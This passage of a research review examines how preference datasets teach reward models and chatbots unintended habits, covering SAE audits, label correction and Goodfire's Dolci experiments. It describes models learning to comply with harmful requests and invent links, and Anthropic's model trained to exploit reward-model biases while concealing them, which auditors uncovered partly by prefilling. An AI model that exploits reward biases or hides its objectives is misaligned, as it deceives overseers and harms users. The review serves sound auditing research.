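The average share is 67%, which is high for about four active features per pair. HH-RLHF is the exception, and most of the loss there occurs before the SAE is applied. A classifier using all 1,536 embedding dimensions reached only 0.647, so the embeddings lack much of what the reward model learned. They probably also contain little information about whether an answer is correct, which is one reason the researchers removed mathematics and programming questions from all the datasets.

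The reward model may be equally accurate without using the same features, since two predictors can agree on most pairs for different reasons, as the robot experiment by Tien and colleagues showed. The comparison therefore shows only that a few simple features can account for most of the predictable choices. They may not account for the reward model's scores.

Some raters in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose an answer. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, against 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The high rate for random features suggests that the test was lenient, and the judge also counted a match when the rater liked something that the feature described as absent. The 27-point difference is still good evidence that the SAE picks up properties that people notice.

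### Correcting the labels

LMArena users' preference against refusals is partly a preference for harmful answers. In the pairs with the largest values of this feature, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other subjects.

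The corrected reward model still failed on more than half of the safety questions, and the test did not include a chatbot trained on its scores. A plain search for phrases such as "I can't assist with that request" would also find many of the same pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for correcting labels than for using the SAE.

Swapping labels overrules the people who voted. This is easy to defend when they preferred responses that helped with a crime, but it would be harder when they preferred Markdown, because the developer would only be replacing the users' taste with the developer's own.

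The same correction also changes the public chatbot ranking that LMArena calculates from its votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A company that uses LMArena scores to choose between versions of a model may therefore select for compliance with harmful requests, even if it never trains on the votes.

### A feature that predicts choices without causing them

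A reward model can learn a feature whether or not that feature influenced the raters, and the low win rate for sustainability in Community Alignment shows why this matters. About 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the low win rate. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. For example, someone who asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event received advice about renting clothes and thrift shopping.

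The raters probably disliked the mentions of sustainability because they were irrelevant. But if nearly all such mentions in the data are irrelevant, a reward model can fit the labels equally well by penalising irrelevance or by penalising sustainability. The two rules give different scores only on new prompts where sustainability is relevant, such as a question about how to reduce a household's emissions. A developer could separate the two rules by adding pairs that compare relevant environmental advice with a worse answer.

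The regression cannot separate them either, because it considers one feature at a time and controls only for length. Its coefficient for sustainability includes the effects of other features that tend to accompany it. This is a problem when a developer wants to know what people value, but not when predicting what a reward model might learn, since the model trains on the same correlations.

### Could 32 features include a rare word?

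The average feature is active in 4/32, or 12.5%, of pairs. The rarest named feature in the seven datasets, which concerns instructions to answer with a single word, is active in about 1% of LMArena's pairs. The method can find a fixed phrase if it is common enough. For example, a feature for the absence of "As an AI" is active in 11% of PRISM's pairs.

A word like "goblin" is much harder to find. If it appears in one answer in a thousand, it distinguishes the answers in only about 0.2% of pairs. It also barely changes the embedding of a long answer. The SAE learns the 32 features that best reconstruct the differences across the whole dataset, and a feature for this word would barely improve that reconstruction.

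A larger SAE would help somewhat. With 128 features instead of 32, the number of distinct, well-described features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. Movva and colleagues prefer 32 because the larger SAEs contained more duplicates and did not predict the raters' choices any better. But average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an SAE has missed something rare. If raters always chose the answer with "goblin" in it, a feature for that word would turn guesses into certain predictions in 0.2% of pairs, raising overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

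Counting words suits this case better. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, about 200 would contain the word in only one answer. If the raters had no preference, the chosen answer would contain it in about 100 of these. After correcting for a search through 50,000 words, a count of about 135 would be statistically significant. A weaker preference, such as 120 out of 200, would go unnoticed.

The SAE could still have found a preference that led to the goblins. In the dataset used to train Tülu 3, one feature, a serious tone without humour or playfulness, lowers the win rate by 12 points. The method might similarly have found a preference for playful answers in data from the Nerdy personality. OpenAI wanted that preference, so the result would have looked reassuring unless someone also counted words like "goblin".

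### Reward scores before and after training

The features in a dataset show what a reward model could learn from it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured what two reward models had learned, using their scores. GPT-4 Turbo labelled all the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted a regression:

reward = α + Σ β × feature

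Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not, α is a separate constant for each pair of answers, and β is the feature imprint. Since α absorbs whatever the two answers share, the imprint is the difference in reward between answers with and without a feature, with the other features held constant.

They compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The later one was trained on the same data as the earlier one, plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This comparison links a change in the reward to particular training data, which measuring only the finished model cannot do. However, it depends on a list of features chosen in advance and on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which may change with a different labelling model.

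The later model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Noise in the data may explain part of this, because GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of pairs.

To test the reward model's sensitivity to style, Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong ranking rose by 13%.

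Editing the text changed some rankings. But the researchers analysed only pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same, so they did not test the large imprint of harmlessness. They also edited the answers rather than the reward model's activations.

### Removing features from the activations

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith and Brinkmann (2024) made an early attempt to edit the activations themselves. They trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the older language model GPT-J. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, too many to remove one at a time, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of removing each feature from the gradient of the reward with respect to that feature. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one by one, and scored the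 answers again.

Some of the features were clearly unintended. The reward model penalized web addresses so heavily that it scored an irrelevant fact about Paris above an answer that contained them. It gave a correct answer a higher score if the chatbot added that the user was right and the chatbot was wrong, or if the conversation included "Thank you" and "No problem!"

Removing a feature usually moved the score in the expected direction. For example, removing the feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. But the change rarely explained the whole difference in score between two answers, and removing the five most important features for web addresses did not close that gap. The SAE may have split the concept among many features, or the reward model may have used information that the SAE did not capture. Smith and Brinkmann also looked only at the 2,000 pairs with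 the largest differences in reward, which favours strong effects.

In the comments on the post, a reader counted the same strings in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected one in 940. The reward model's bias against web addresses could have come from this imbalance, which the reader found without an SAE.

Another reader asked whether anyone could have found these features by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. The reply was that an SAE can also reveal what else an edit changes. For example, someone who shortens an answer may accidentally remove the final full stop, and punctuation also affected this reward model's scores. An SAE would therefore be a useful check on matched pairs.

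### Calculating the reward from named features

In an ordinary reward model, the reward is a linear function of the last layer's activations, w · h + b. Suppose that an SAE rebuilds h as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the activity fᵢ of its feature, with an error e left over. Then

reward = b + Σ fᵢ × (w · dᵢ) + w · e

The product w · dᵢ measures how much a feature adds to the reward per unit of activity. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses it to rank all of an SAE's features without running the model again. The last term is the part of the reward that the features don't account for.

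Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model without that term. Their model, SARM, calculates the reward from the features alone:

reward = Σ wᵢ × zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of a feature and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers first train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model using ordinary web text. They then discard the later layers, freeze the SAE, and train the earlier layers and the weights wᵢ on preference pairs. The largest version has about 65,000 features, at most 192 of which are active for one answer.

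This version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with more parameters. When the researchers replaced the trained SAE with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4%. A reward model can therefore expose its features without losing accuracy, although two smaller versions scored only 62.5% and 64.2%.

The feature names need checking. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." This stock closing has no ethical content, so the reward model may be rewarding a verbal habit instead. Preference training may also blur the features, because it changes the layers that feed the SAE and has no term that keeps each feature's meaning fixed.

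*SparseRM* (2025) describes a lighter reward model built from an SAE's features. One of the most prominent features for judging truthfulness was for "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Such a feature may work well on a test of common misconceptions but lower the score of a harmless joke elsewhere.

In SARM, changing a feature's weight always changes the scores of answers in which the feature is active. Multiplying wᵢ by c changes an answer's reward by (c − 1) × wᵢ × zᵢ. Zhang and colleagues used one dataset to find the feature most closely associated with safe answers, changed its weight, and scored the answers in RewardBench 2. The correct answers to safety questions scored higher, while the scores of all other answers, including the unsafe answers to the same questions, barely changed.

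Arithmetic guarantees that the edit changes the scores, but not that the change is so selective. This selectivity shows that the feature is active mainly in safe answers. Someone would have to train a chatbot on the changed reward to learn whether the edit makes it safer.

### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs should be tested against strong baselines. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained classifiers on a language model's activations. For each task, they picked the standard method that did best on validation data. When they added SAE-based classifiers to the candidates, average performance fell slightly. The SAEs gave no average advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong.

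They were also less robust to changes in the input. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that classification and discovery are different tasks. A classifier for flattery needs labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect flattery, whereas discovery is a search for concepts that nobody has specified beforehand. The researchers accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but consider them powerful for finding unknown ones. Two of these researchers, Movva and Emma Pierson, also worked on the study of the seven datasets.

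The distinction is sound, but discovery should still be compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also made this comparison. In a dataset of human and machine-written texts, an SAE feature for punctuation separated the two surprisingly well, because the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature led them to many wrong labels. Both findings were useful, but ordinary logistic regression led them to the same problems.

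Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge one advantage of SAEs. A simple classifier finds the single direction that best separates two groups, whereas an SAE can divide the difference into several independent features. This matters for preference data, where an answer may win because of its layout, tone and willingness to comply. They describe their work as one data point, not a rejection of SAEs.

For a comparison more relevant to preference data, Movva and colleagues tested the SAE against Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that shows individual pairs to a language model and asks it to propose principles behind the choices. Each method supplied ten features for each of five datasets. Of the SAE's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the raters' choices, compared with 28 for the earlier method. The earlier method also missed LMArena users' preferences for Markdown and for unsafe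 answers. When the researchers put both sets of features into the same regression, 34 of the SAE's features and 21 of the earlier method's remained significant, so each method had found something the other had missed.

This supports using SAEs to find common features that nobody has named, but the case for them is weaker when a developer already knows what to remove. To correct a reward model's bias towards certain formats, *SteerRM* (2026) creates pairs of answers that differ in format, finds the SAE features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes a similar correction for features that react when the wording of an answer changes but its meaning does not. Anyone who has such pairs can also use the difference-of-means correction that Fein and colleagues applied to length, which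 requires no SAE.

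## The Dolci dataset: predicting what training will teach

Movva and colleagues listed features that a model could learn from seven preference datasets, but did not train a chatbot to see which ones it would learn. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues from the interpretability company Goodfire audited Dolci, an open dataset of 259,922 preference pairs, and then trained language models on it to check the audit.

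The research institute Ai2 (AllenAI) built Dolci for its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 (2026) publishes the individual pairs, the training recipes and the checkpoints between stages, so outsiders can change one thing and rerun a stage. According to Lambert, the chosen answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model, so many of Dolci's labels do not record anyone's judgement.

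Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's companion set of SFT examples, then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. This SAE describes the data in terms of concepts that the model about to be trained already computes, whereas Movva and colleagues' SAE worked on embeddings from a separate model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post about the same work, argues that using the model's own activations is better than having a language model read the pairs, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach. The researchers did not test the two approaches against each other.

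### Starting from features of the answers

The feature-first pipeline searches for parts of the dataset where the chosen answers show more of a concept than the rejected ones. A single SAE feature is often too narrow to count as a concept, so Bhalla and colleagues group features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters.

Next, they sort the preference pairs into 512 groups with similar content, typically about 400 pairs each. To do this, they add up each cluster's activity in both answers and ignore which answer was chosen. Sorting by the difference between chosen and rejected answers would build that difference into every group, so testing for it would be circular.

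They then calculate how far each pair leans toward each feature cluster. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. The lean is

u = (features present only in the chosen answer − features present only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster

Finally, they compare the pairs inside a group with all the others:

Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it

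Suppose a cluster contains 20 features related to web links. In one pair, seven appear only in the chosen answer and one appears only in the rejected answer, so u is (7 − 1)/20 = 0.3. If u averages 0.25 over 400 pairs about where to find help and 0.05 over the rest of the dataset, Δ is 0.20, which means link features are more strongly associated with chosen answers in those 400 pairs than elsewhere.

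Subtracting the outside average removes differences found across the whole dataset. For example, if chosen answers are generally longer, many features will appear in them more often, whatever the subject.

The pipeline also reports Δ in standard deviations and in standard errors. If u has a standard deviation of 0.4, then Δ is half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Its standard error is 0.4/√400 = 0.02, so Δ is 10 standard errors from zero. In the notes to its public Dolci viewer, Goodfire advises using the number of standard errors only for ranking, because the pairs are not independent and so it overstates the evidence.

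To remove flukes, the researchers recalculate Δ on each half of the dataset and keep a result only if its sign is the same in both. This filter is weak because a combination with no real effect will pass about half the time, and 814 feature clusters and 512 groups give more than 400,000 combinations. Ranking the results by the smaller of the two halves' effects is a stronger safeguard.

### Starting from prompts

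A developer who knows only that chosen answers contain more refusals can't tell whether to worry, because a model should refuse to help build a bomb but should still give ordinary advice. The prompt-first pipeline is meant to separate such cases.

It clusters SAE features twice. Prompt clusters group features that are active in the same prompts, such as requests for illicit fiction. Answer clusters group features that change together between rejected and chosen answers, such as features of refusals. For each prompt cluster, Bhalla and colleagues select the examples whose prompts express it most strongly. They measure how much the chosen answers in those examples differ from the rejected ones along each answer cluster, and subtract the average difference for the remaining examples. If the result is large and positive, they predict that training will move the model's answers toward that answer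 cluster on prompts of this kind.

### Checking the predictions by training

To test both pipelines, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama model on Dolci with DPO for one pass through the data. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after this training and ran the SAE on both sets. They then compared the change in each feature cluster with the change predicted from the preference pairs.

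The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9) for the feature-first pipeline and 58% for the prompt-first pipeline. The 90% figure is impressive because DPO can also shift probability to text that appears in neither answer.

In a separate study, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used only activations on the DPO preference dataset to predict how the values expressed by Olmo 3 7B changed during training. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

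Two aspects of Bhalla and colleagues' test make the agreement easier to achieve. The prompts came from the training dataset, so the test does not cover the unfamiliar requests a released chatbot would receive. The same SAE also produced the predictions and the measurements, so any habit it has no feature for is missing from both and cannot lower R².

The prompt-first predictions are harder to confirm because many of the prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs each. Training processed 128 pairs at a time, so such a cluster would supply about one pair every eight batches, and the other pairs could easily teach something that works against it. The result is also difficult to measure, because a random sample would need about 100,000 Dolci prompts to include 100 from the cluster. The researchers therefore wrote or collected 100 prompts for each of four narrow behaviours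 that the pipeline had predicted.

### What Dolci taught

The feature-first pipeline predicted that training would weaken refusals. In many of the pairs behind this prediction, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, the chosen answer complied, and the rejected answer refused. After DPO, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 21.7% of requests in a set of safety tests, up from 15.7%. It also complied with 98.8% of harmless requests, up from 88.8%, so part of the change was an improvement. Sun and colleagues likewise found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Goodfire had earlier reported a harmful behaviour that emerged during DPO in the previous generation of Olmo models.

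The table gives the results for the four narrow behaviours. A lower figure is better in every row.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Links that lead nowhere, on sensitive topics (total for 100 prompts) | 37 | 412 |
| Praise for the user's physics question (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Correctly naming a benchmark from an anonymous description | 8% | 25% |
| Typical elements of a crude kind of fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 |

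The physics questions contained nonsensical equations, which the model should have questioned. In Dolci, one chosen answer tells a frustrated user that their concern is "profoundly valid", while the rejected answer defines a photon. Fifteen general sycophancy tests showed little change after DPO, so a developer who relied on them would have missed this.

The links are an example of a feature that usually accompanies a helpful answer. Real web addresses help a reader who wants support services, but the model learned to produce addresses whether or not they existed. The researchers counted an address as false if it did not respond to an automated request. Some working sites reject such requests, so the totals may be slightly high, but that could hardly explain an elevenfold rise.

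The benchmark result is more ambiguous. Bhalla and colleagues worry that a model that recognises tests can no longer be evaluated reliably. But in the Dolci examples they show, the chosen and rejected answers both name the right dataset, and the chosen one adds an explanation. Their test gives credit when the right name appears in the answer, so a model that had just become more talkative and mentioned several candidates would also score higher.

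The fan fiction is about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen answers contain the story, and the rejected ones are refusals. Ai2 points out that few researchers would think to test for this, though they already knew to test refusals. The labels may have little to do with anyone's taste in stories. If the small model refused such requests and the large one didn't, Dolci's recipe would mark the refusal as worse.

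### Four ways to keep a trait out

Bhalla and colleagues compare several ways to counter unwanted features found in the data. All are based on the idea that if something other than the model's weights already accounts for a trait in the chosen answers, training will change the weights less to produce it. They call this explaining the trait away.

Reward shaping adds a correction to the DPO formula. Let m be the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, and s a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, read from a probe or an SAE feature. The probability that the model assigns to the label becomes

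P(chosen over rejected) = σ(m + λ × (s_chosen − s_rejected))

where λ sets the strength. At the start of training m is zero, so without the correction P is 50%. Suppose the chosen answer mentions goblins and the correction is +2. P is then already 88%, and the pair's push on the model shrinks from 0.5 to 0.12. If the rejected answer has the goblins, the correction is −2 and the push grows to 0.88. The effect resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, but here the researchers choose λ by trial.

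Steering during training adds the trait's direction to the model's activations while it processes the training answers. This makes text with the trait more likely, so the weights need to change less to fit it. After training, the developers stop adding the direction. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, corrected for length by removing a direction from a finished reward model.

Inoculation prompting has a similar effect but uses a written instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put an instruction to show the unwanted trait before fine-tuning examples and leave it out when they use the model. The model then shows much less of the trait than one trained on the same data without the instruction. For goblins, Bhalla and colleagues instructed the model to use the word "goblin" three to six times per answer, in phrases such as "config goblin".

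Token filtering uses a classifier to score each word for the trait, then leaves the high-scoring words out of training and keeps the rest of the answer.

### Goblin Weave

Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in the data so that they could test these countermeasures on traits whose cause they knew. One was Goblin Weave, the habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations of all kinds. The others in the main comparison were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and conflict avoidance (declining to take a position). The altered data for each trait consisted of 87,000 SFT examples and 13,680 preference pairs (about 5% of Dolci) in which only the chosen answer showed the trait.

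After training on the altered data, the model mentioned goblins in about 50% of its answers to OLMES, Ai2's suite of tests in subjects such as mathematics and logic. That was about ten times the rate in the preference data. If SFT had produced a rate of 5%, DPO would have needed to multiply the odds of a goblin answer by about 19 to reach 50%. In one answer to an everyday request, the model explained the lung disease sarcoidosis as a party of sneaky goblins.

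All four countermeasures substantially reduced the planted traits, though the size of the reduction varied by trait and method. Token filtering was less reliable than the other three for the broad traits because no single word makes an answer evasive or overconfident, whereas Goblin Weave consists of one word. A probe for goblins perfectly separated answers with goblins from answers without them on 200 new prompts.

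The experiment is good evidence that the method can fix a known fault. Goodfire presents it as proof that the method can also find one, but the evidence for that is weaker because the researchers built the probe from examples of a trait they had already named. The trait was also far more conspicuous than OpenAI's. A simple word count would have found it, because thousands of altered answers each contained several goblins.

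Reward shaping can also strengthen a trait if the sign of the correction is reversed. Bhalla and colleagues used this method to make a model more playful. It lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by 1.4 percentage points at λ = 4 and by 10.7 points at λ = 32. Counting creature words in these models' answers would show whether rewarding playfulness alone can make those words more common.

### Over-formatted answers

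The researchers next tried the countermeasures on habits that models learn from the unaltered Dolci dataset. DPO made the Llama model use more bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. Freeburg had no such before-and-after comparison for em dashes, but this one covers only one model and one dataset.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one of the five habits at a time, and counted all five with a text search. They express the result as recovery:

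recovery = (rate after DPO − rate with the countermeasure) / (rate after DPO − rate before DPO)

If DPO raised the share of answers with tables from 10% to 30%, and a countermeasure brought it down to 15%, recovery would be 75%. Recovery above 100% means the model uses the format less than it did before DPO.

Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, generally with little loss of accuracy on OLMES. The results varied a good deal with the tool that supplied the trait score. Most methods also reduced formats the researchers had not targeted. For example, a probe trained to recognise bold text can detect heavy formatting in general.

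This side effect complicates the ranking because the overall comparison averages recovery across formats that the researchers were not trying to change, so a method scores well partly by being imprecise. That imprecision suits a developer who wants plainer answers but is a drawback for one who wants fewer emojis and still needs tables.

Scores from SAE features were more precise but reduced formatting less. The researchers suggest that the SAE splits each format among several features, such as one for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Suppressing only one still allows the others to grow.

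### Restoring refusals

The researchers extended the refusal tests to models of up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in the safety tests. Filtering here means deleting the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer most clearly refused and the chosen one did not.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
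| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Tulu used a different preference dataset, so the problem is not unique to Dolci. Filtering out one pair in twenty and repeating the training removed the whole increase in harmful answers, which shows that those pairs caused it. The models kept nearly all of their gains in accuracy.

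Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which reduced harmful answers the most. But it made three of the four models less willing to answer harmless requests than they had been before DPO. Olmo 3 7B complied with 89.6% of these requests before DPO, 98.0% after ordinary DPO, 93.2% with filtering and 80.4% with reward shaping. On all four models, filtering produced no more harmful answers than the model gave before DPO and left it more willing to help with harmless requests. For a developer who cares about both safety and helpfulness, filtering looks like the better choice at these settings, although a weaker reward correction might do as well.

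Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals. Steering worked less well than expected when the researchers applied it to the chosen answers, and the trained models became less responsive to the refusal direction. Steering worked better when applied to the rejected answers, where the refusals were. For Tulu, this lowered harmful answers to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the first version.

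### When removing the examples does not help

The countermeasures did much less for the four narrow behaviours. Deleting 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained web addresses worked best against false links, which fell from 412 to 354. That undid about 15% of the increase and was the only statistically significant improvement. Reward shaping lowered the physics praise from 2.18 to 1.80. This would be a recovery of 44%, but with only 100 prompts it could be due to chance.

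Filtering did almost nothing to reduce the fan fiction. The score was 3.91 after deleting the cluster the audit had found, slightly higher than with ordinary DPO, and 3.83 after deleting pairs by keyword. The researchers then searched the SFT data and found a much larger cluster of the same stories. They suspect that the model had already learned the genre, and that other fan fiction in the preference data strengthened it. Engels and Nanda similarly found, in work with Gemini, that deleting prompts did not remove a behaviour that the teacher model's answers had passed on.

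Goodfire says its method traces behaviours back to the responsible data. Retraining supports that claim for refusals. The audit also correctly predicted what would happen with fan fiction, but it did not find enough of the cause to prevent the behaviour. A developer therefore needs to retrain without the suspected examples before concluding that they caused a behaviour.

General sycophancy also seems to come mainly from an earlier stage. The model already scored high on sycophancy tests before DPO, and Dolci contains few clearly sycophantic answers outside physics. Strengthening the reward correction lowered sycophancy to roughly its level after SFT but no further, and a very strong correction reduced accuracy.

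### What the audit could miss

A feature that the labels favour equally in every group has a Δ of zero, because the inside and outside averages are the same. The prompt-first pipeline also subtracts the dataset's average. Yet a preference for flattery on every subject would probably affect more users than one confined to physics. Goodfire's viewer shows whether each feature cluster is more common in chosen answers overall, so an auditor can find such a preference, but only by looking beyond the default ranking. The ranking could also miss goblins planted in random pairs, unless the sorting step happened to put those pairs in one group.

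The feature-first pipeline can also miss rare words. It counts a feature as present only if the feature is active on more than 1% of an answer's tokens. If a 300-token answer contains one goblin metaphor and the feature is active on two tokens, that is only 0.7%, so the pair would count as having no goblins, even if the labels favoured the word every time. The pipeline also discards feature clusters with fewer than four members, and the viewer hides those with fewer than ten. The prompt-first pipeline can instead use a feature's strongest activation, which would register a single mention, but it drops features that appear in fewer than 200 examples.

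The SAE may also have no feature for a habit. On Dolci, it reconstructs 83% of the variation in the model's activations, and the remaining 17% may contain concepts that neither pipeline can detect. An independent check, such as comparing word frequencies before and after training, could reveal changes that the SAE missed.

The experiments cover a single DPO stage, so they do not show whether the audit can predict growth over several generations. A slight preference may rank low on the audit's list and have little effect in one stage, but it can compound if later stages keep favouring it, as Roe and colleagues showed with their DPO chains. Developers could repeat the audit before each round, using pairs that contain the latest model's answers. This is harder with reinforcement learning because the model generates its answers during training, so there is no complete dataset to inspect beforehand.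 Goodfire plans to extend the method to SFT and to live monitoring of reinforcement learning, which would require updating the predictions as the model changes.

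## A model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and the teams that audited it

There is no complete list of the habits that models learn from Dolci, so we can't tell how many of them an audit of Dolci missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested auditors against a known answer. They trained a model at Anthropic to exploit a list of reward-model biases, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to investigate the model.

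### Teaching a model what reward models like

The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and health advice that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote roughly 520,000 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and food blogs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. The researchers continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on these documents. On multiple-choice questions about them, the probability the model gave to the correct answers rose from 42% to 90%.

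Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. For SFT, they instructed the model to write answers that would maximise its reward-model score, then deleted the instruction and the model's planning notes. During reinforcement learning, a language model checked each rollout for the 47 biases and rewarded any it found. A quarter of the prompts tried to make the model reveal what it knew about the biases, and answers that did so received a large penalty. The rate of such answers fell from 39% after SFT to 3%.

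The table gives the percentage of answers that exploited a bias, among those where the bias could apply.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23 | 17 |
| After the documents | 21 | 20 |
| After SFT | 33 | 34 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37 | 45 |

The original rates are above zero because some ordinary recipes contain chocolate. One held-out bias was for ending a poem with a rhyme about the task. The researchers had tried to remove every SFT example where a held-out bias could apply, yet exploitation of these biases more than doubled. When they repeated the training without the documents, exploitation rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the spread to held-out biases depended on what the model had learned from the documents.

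The filter missed a few examples of held-out biases, but the spread also occurred in a run without SFT. Reinforcement learning could still have strengthened a held-out bias that tended to appear in the same answers as a trained one.

In another test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks. The model had to answer a question about a different article. It adopted the new preference more often when the article describing the bias attributed it to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models like. By "objective" they mean only that the model's behavior is consistent with pursuing that goal in many settings, including new ones. This test supports their conclusion less strongly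 than the held-out biases do, because the difference also grew, though less, in models that had never seen the documents.

### What the four teams could see

Three teams from Anthropic received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The sample of pretraining text had 4.5 million sequences, of which one in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The fourth team, from outside the company, could only talk to the model. To win, a team had to attribute the odd behaviour to known reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to find out that the model knew about the biases.

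| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Conversation, then SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Conversation, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents.

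Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and having the model continue it. Their text imitated a private note that began "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. They found the documents by searching the data for Carlos Mendoza, a name that had appeared in a rollout. The search worked by luck, because the model that wrote the documents happened to overuse that name. Without it they would have found the documents only slightly later, since they were already planning to search for "reward model", which would have worked too.

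Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It could not rule out that someone had trained each behaviour into the model separately. Access to the training data would have helped. Outsiders who tried to explain ChatGPT's goblins had the same difficulty. Anthropic has since repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and reports that this version also withstands questioning.

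Team 3 never used the weights, so its success depended on the data. But having both the data and the weights does not guarantee success. Before the game, a researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 investigated a prototype for nine hours and failed. The teams also differed in size and experience, so their times are a poor measure of which method is best.

Team 1's quick success is limited evidence for SAEs, because an ordinary search can produce a similar result. When Marks and colleagues later used the team's sentence as a query for a small embedding model, which finds texts with similar meanings, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. But the search usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, while SAE features could still lead from such an example to the documents. Two features related to the biases were also active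 on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in generic conversations.

### AuditBench and models that are harder to question

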